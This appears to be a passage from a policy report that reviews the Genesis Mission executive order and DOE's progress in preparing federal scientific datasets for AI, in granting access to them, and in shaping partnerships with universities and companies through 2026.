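The largest federal effort on scientific data since the Plan is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls federal scientific datasets the world's largest collection of their kind but gives no count to support this. The Plan had warned four months earlier that other countries were ahead.

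### What the order requires

The secretary of energy must build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, cloud computing, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models, which learn from a large body of data in one field and can then be used for many tasks in that field. Researchers would also use the platform to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments.

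The platform may draw on open data, federally curated data, proprietary data, and synthetic data from DOE's computers. It could therefore hold both a public archive of telescope images and a company's confidential alloy tests, under different rules. The order provides for "secure access to appropriate datasets", within the limits of classification, privacy and intellectual property law, but does not promise to make any of this data public. Genesis therefore relies more on controlled and partner access than on public release.

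The secretary must write standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing with outside partners. DOE must also decide who owns and may sell the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Partners must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity, and DOE must vet each user. Trump set no deadline for any of these terms. Like the Plan, the order leaves open whether a company may train a commercial model on the data.

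### Has DOE met the data deadlines?

The order gave DOE until March 24, 2026, to identify an initial set of data and model assets and to plan how to add datasets from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies. DOE does not appear to have published the list or the plan, though the order did not require it to.

The work was probably unfinished at the deadline. Three days later, DOE described in slides titled *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) a team of "data detectives" whose job was to find out what data was available and where. An expert group was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. DOE wrote in an April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, that it was "standing up" its system for access control, licensing and audits.

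In May, *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) still listed data use agreements with universities and companies among the major challenges. Grisham, who co-leads the data team, also listed "mosaic effects", in which combining harmless datasets reveals something sensitive. Another open problem was how to treat access by AI agents as opposed to people.

DOE had until August 21 to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one national challenge, and it seems to have met that deadline. In June, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a test flight vehicle designed with AI, which it called "the first tangible demonstration of the platform" (NNSA, 2026). According to CDO Magazine, the version DOE showed in July will give users commercial AI models, simulation agents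 and national laboratory datasets through a single sign-on. These demonstrations are evidence that the technology works, but they aren't evidence that outside researchers can get the data.

The energy secretary's first annual report to the president was due on November 24, 2026. It must cover how far DOE has integrated its data and what its partnerships have produced. DOE does not appear to have published it by early December.

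### How DOE prepares the data

Congress paid for much of this work before the Plan existed. The budget law of July 4, 2025 gave DOE $150 million, available through September 30, 2026. The national laboratories were to work with industry to structure, clean and preprocess DOE's scientific data for AI, and to start building self-improving models for science. The law's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires DOE to provide the models to the scientific community, but not the data.

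In December 2025, DOE announced more than $320 million in awards, funded partly by that law (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Two of the awards went to the programs that do the most to prepare the data. Four laboratories received $40 million for the American Science Cloud, and Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). Not all of the money was for new work, since DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024. The executive order committed no money.

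The American Science Cloud is supposed to help researchers find and use data scattered across DOE's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities, where visiting scientists book time on large instruments. The datasets mostly stay where they are. The cloud's *Data Catalog*, a "catalog of catalogs," records what each dataset is, where it is and how to get it. According to Grisham, the laboratory or program that owns a dataset remains responsible for curating it and controlling access.

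Grisham described three levels of documentation. Every dataset gets a basic entry that software can read. A data card explains the dataset's background, structure and terms of use to people and AI systems. The best published datasets also get a data sheet, which people write by hand to record the data's limitations and the informal knowledge of the scientists who made it.

The university battery laboratory from the earlier example might find a national laboratory's conductivity measurements in the catalog, read the card and ask for access. If the measurements belonged to a company, they would probably be in a guarded enclave. The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* says that data providers will control access to such enclaves and what data leaves them.

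Local control should make owners more willing to take part, and it leaves decisions with people who understand the data. But it also means an outsider may learn from the catalog that a dataset exists and still not get access to it.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds the models and sets common practices for AI-ready data. According to DOE's March slides, its job also included introducing companies to laboratory teams and drafting "lightweight agreements" between them. The access partners get in practice may therefore depend largely on these agreements.

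### Who can use the data so far?

DOE gave its own scientists access first. In May 2026, Childers (2026) told particle physicists in *Intro to AmSC for HEP* that only users at DOE laboratories could log in to the American Science Cloud. The status page for the cloud's catalog listed the service as available to "Early Users only" and gave October 1 as the planned date for adding data sensitivity labels.

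DOE widened the group on July 22, when it chose 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported that the funding round gives 342 participating organizations access to the American Science Cloud. DOE's announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), promised the teams agent software, commercial AI models and supercomputers, but did not mention datasets.

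By October, DOE counted 297 projects in the first-year cohort, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In one of them, a team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to give AI models more training data.

Of the 342 organizations in the July round, 157 were companies and 142 were universities. These counts overstate the companies' role, because universities led 168 of the 278 projects and companies led 19. DOE also required applicants for its larger awards to have a private-sector partner, as Wilkinson (2026) noted in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

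The biggest AI companies are connected to Genesis separately, through memorandums of understanding with DOE. In December 2025, DOE named 24 organizations that had signed one, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Kratsios called them "24 new research partnerships", but according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories had either expressed interest or already had projects with DOE. The announcement does not grant any of them access to data. In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), OpenAI described its memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities".

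So far the companies have publicly promised more than they have received. Wilkinson reported in October 2026 that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a public-private group that DOE launched in February. Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. If the companies valued these contributions at the prices customers pay, providing them may cost much less.

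Companies might still receive data indirectly, when scientists give laboratory measurements to a commercial model for analysis. Grisham's slides show some language models running on DOE's own computers and others in the cloud. When a model runs on a company's servers, the contract determines whether the company may keep the data or train on it. DOE does not appear to have published those terms.

DOE does not appear to have published a list of datasets that partners may train on, or a collection the public can download through the platform. Anyone can still use the data laboratories already publish on their own sites. DOE's *Genesis Mission* website promises to "open parts" of the platform to qualified researchers, innovators and companies, but gives no date.

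Other agencies plan to contribute data too. On July 22, the White House announced that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion in total to Genesis. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes some of the data they would bring:

| Data | Planned use | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running health studies from the Department of Health and Human Services | Find causes of chronic disease, together with environmental data on chemicals | "Secure access", with no list of users |
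| Veterans' health records, and genomes from the Million Veteran Program | Train models on DOE supercomputers to detect disease earlier | Veterans Affairs and DOE; no company named |
| Childhood cancer data | Train models across hundreds of rare subtypes | DOE supercomputers; no outside users named |
| More than 150 petabytes from NASA's telescopes, spacecraft and satellites | Make discoveries in astronomy, space weather and Earth science | NASA and DOE; NASA already publishes much of its data |

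The veterans' records are among the most sensitive, and a model trained on them could leak details if it left government computers. The White House did not specify who may use the finished models.

### Laboratories and programs that would produce new data

The proposal for automated laboratories has made the most visible progress of the Plan's actions on new data. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that NSF announced a $400 million national network of programmable cloud laboratories, for which NSF would provide $380 million and philanthropists upwards of $20 million. NSF had asked for proposals about a week before the White House published the Plan, so the Plan did not start this project.

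In a programmable cloud laboratory, a chemist writes an experiment as a set of computer instructions and sends it over the internet. Robots mix the samples and run the tests, and the laboratory returns the results. This setup suits AI because the system can record every temperature, quantity and failed attempt in the same format, and an AI model can use each result to choose the next experiment. Whether anyone else can use the data will depend on the terms NSF sets for the laboratories and their users.

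A focused-research organization might spend five years building one large dataset that is too much work for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. X-Labs are a similar way to fund independent teams. The Wilson Center's review covers neither, so it offers no evidence that the Plan's recommendation has produced new data.

The genome program is just as hard to trace. The White House hoped that sequencing life on federal lands would help train biological models, but it only recommended that agencies "explore" the idea, which they could do without starting a program. Its July list of Genesis projects includes an Interior Department project to combine data the department already collects on minerals, water and biological systems, but does not mention a sequencing program.

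### What the White House asked Congress to do

In its March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House asked Congress to fund federal datasets in AI-ready form for "industry and academia" to use in training. The Plan's nine science actions had not named industry as a user or called for opening existing data.

The new wording is much closer to what Google and OpenAI requested in 2025. It would also help academic researchers, and it might help small companies more than large ones that can afford to clean public data themselves. But it is only a request to Congress, which does not itself give anyone access.

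Congress does not appear to have acted on the request by early December 2026. Senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February, before the White House published the framework. In June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a discussion draft of a broad House AI bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Neither bill appears to have become law.

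### How the data actions fit into the wider record

As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center judged that the administration had completed seven of the Plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54, and that work was in progress on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public evidence, though agencies may have worked on some of them without announcing it.

An action can be "completed" without any researcher obtaining data, because the term means only that an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new program. The written review covers cloud laboratories and the National AI Research Resource but does not assess the actions on scientific datasets.

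The Wilson Center found that departments had made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. OMB's delay on the CIPSEA regulations is notable because OMB could satisfy that recommendation just by issuing them.

### Disputes over money, staff and company benefits

Critics of Genesis mostly object to the cuts accompanying it. At a House hearing in December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, welcomed the program but warned that cuts to DOE would harm it. She cited a proposed 7 percent cut to DOE's Office of Science, billions of dollars in terminated grants and the firing of scientists, Zhang reported. Asad Ramzanali, a senior White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should not replace the work of other agencies (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

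This objection matters especially for data because ordinary grants pay for many of the measurements that scientific AI models learn from, so cutting them now leaves less to train on later. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs Genesis, agrees that science needs more funding. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he asked Congress to provide it and to write Genesis into law.

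Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Some of the money does come from DOE's existing budget. AIP reported in July that the department was contributing more than $250 million to the research awards. Whether that counts as diversion depends on what Congress provided the money for and whether the same scientists would have won it for other work. Comparing DOE's spending on each program with what Congress approved would help settle the question.

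Grisham listed the data skills of DOE's staff among the challenges, along with modernizing large stores of old data. DOE's answer is to automate much of the data cleaning, with people guiding the process. That should save a lot of time, but it will not replace the knowledge of departed scientists who understood how old instruments behaved. Continued funding is also uncertain. When the American Science Cloud team took questions early in the project, it had funding for only one year but was optimistic about getting more.

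Companies could also gain more from Genesis than the public does. They could win new customers and help shape tools that scientists depend on, while the public waits for access to the data. But universities lead most of the projects, and the 2025 budget law requires DOE to share models with scientists. The order's policies on ownership, licensing and commercialization will matter more than the number of companies involved, but DOE does not appear to have published them.
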